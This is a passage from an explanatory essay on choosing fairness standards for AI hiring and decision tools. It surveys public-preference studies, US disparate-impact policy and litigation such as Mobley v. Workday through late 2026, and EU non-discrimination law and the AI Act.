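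Companies could also get the standard from the public. In 2023 Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own, and was about as capable. Asking people for principles produced something different from copying their everyday judgements, but a different public at another time might vote for principles that reflect its prejudices.

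To gauge public support for corrected models, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 Americans in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. About half read about an algorithm that recommends applicants for job interviews, and the rest about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some participants were told that, among similar people, the algorithm favoured groups that had suffered discrimination in the past (the "affirmative" version). Others were told that it favoured historically privileged groups, or that it was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. A control group was not told whether it favoured any group.

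Participants of all political views and races liked the algorithm that treated everyone equally and disliked the one that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the equal one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, opinion split by race instead. White participants rated the affirmative algorithm as badly as the one that favoured the privileged, while other participants rated it as highly as the equal one. These disagreements were small compared with the agreement. The type of algorithm accounted for between 14% and 24% of the variation in ratings, measured by partial eta squared, and its interaction with politics or race accounted for 2% to 3%.

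Some participants had first read two paragraphs on how companies or courts had mistreated certain groups, but this made no difference to their ratings. Lima and colleagues think people disagree partly about who has suffered. Liberals named more groups as marginalised, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to name racial minorities.

A developer can't tell which standard to use from the agreement on equal treatment. Participants read only that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend people "regardless of their demographic group". Someone could take that to mean either that the algorithm ignores group membership or that its results are equal, and this is where the two starting assumptions differ.

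### American policy since 2025

In the United States, the argument over standards is now largely about disparate impact. This doctrine requires employers to justify unequal selection rates, so it works much like a bias-transforming measure. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing the doctrine as far as the law allows. According to the order, as the Justice Department quotes it, disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ.

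Trump's second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on 23 July 2025, told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and cites a model that changed the race of historical figures. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them, and a company can comply partly by disclosing its instructions to the model. The White House budget office issued rules in December 2025 for putting these terms into contracts. The order covers only what the government buys. Disclosure would ease some of the worry about developers' hidden norms, but the government is also choosing a standard when it lists which views count as dogma.

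Trump went further in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, objecting that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This objection is fair if a state makes a company misreport a forecast. It is weaker against a hiring rule, because a decision to interview someone is neither true nor false.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, are unconstitutional because they press employers to take race into account. Under the opinion, an employer can use aptitude tests, SAT scores or criminal-background checks that affect groups differently, as long as the practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A challenger must prove that the practice caused the disparity and identify an equally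 effective alternative.

A passage in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) criticises the EEOC for not treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". A model may learn a prejudice from accurate data without anyone intending to discriminate, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination would usually not apply.

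The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, or end private or state-law claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, who could follow it and still lose in court.

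Agencies have acted on it quickly. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures set out how employers can show that a test with unequal results is related to the job, and they are the source of the four-fifths rule. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The EEOC plans to withdraw its own interpretation of the guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency expects to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review.

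In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. A screening model that uses arrest records may reflect police officers' choices about where to look for crime.

### Cases before American courts

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, that could limit how institutions correct for inequality. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the district admits pupils by a lottery, which pupils from richer schools need a higher test score to enter. A group of parents argues that the district designed this policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American ones. Lower courts dismissed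 the case because Asian American pupils still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

The Court will decide whether people who say that a neutral policy targeted them must show that it harmed their group disproportionately. The district's rule resembles separate thresholds, but it uses a school's poverty instead of race. If the parents win, their lawsuit could resume, and public bodies would face a greater risk of being sued when they choose a neutral feature because they expect it to narrow a racial gap. The case concerns a public body, so its effect on private firms would be indirect.

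The main case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's recruitment software. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case.

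On 10 November Workday asked the judge, Rita Lin, to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it made none of the decisions, each employer switches on and configures the features, and most of those who joined have no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says applicants reported the same results at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

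Any standard can be hard to apply, because bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures both compare groups, and nobody can calculate either without knowing who belongs to which group. Workday, for example, says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company had to hand over do not include it.

### The European Union's rules

European law has its own version of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. An employer or bank can defend a rule that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law is meant to change unequal conditions as well as stop new discrimination, and that bias-preserving measures fit this purpose badly. They think a firm that uses such a measure where courts have already found unjustified disparity may give claimants the evidence they need and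 then have to justify itself. They accept that European law doesn't yet impose a general duty to reduce inequality in advance.

The law also limits corrections. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let employers make exceptions for individual men. A model that adds a fixed bonus to every woman's score looks more like the first rule than the second.

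The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, but accurate records of a prejudice would meet that requirement. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure, so developers still have to choose between bias-preserving and bias-transforming measures. It lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

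The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.
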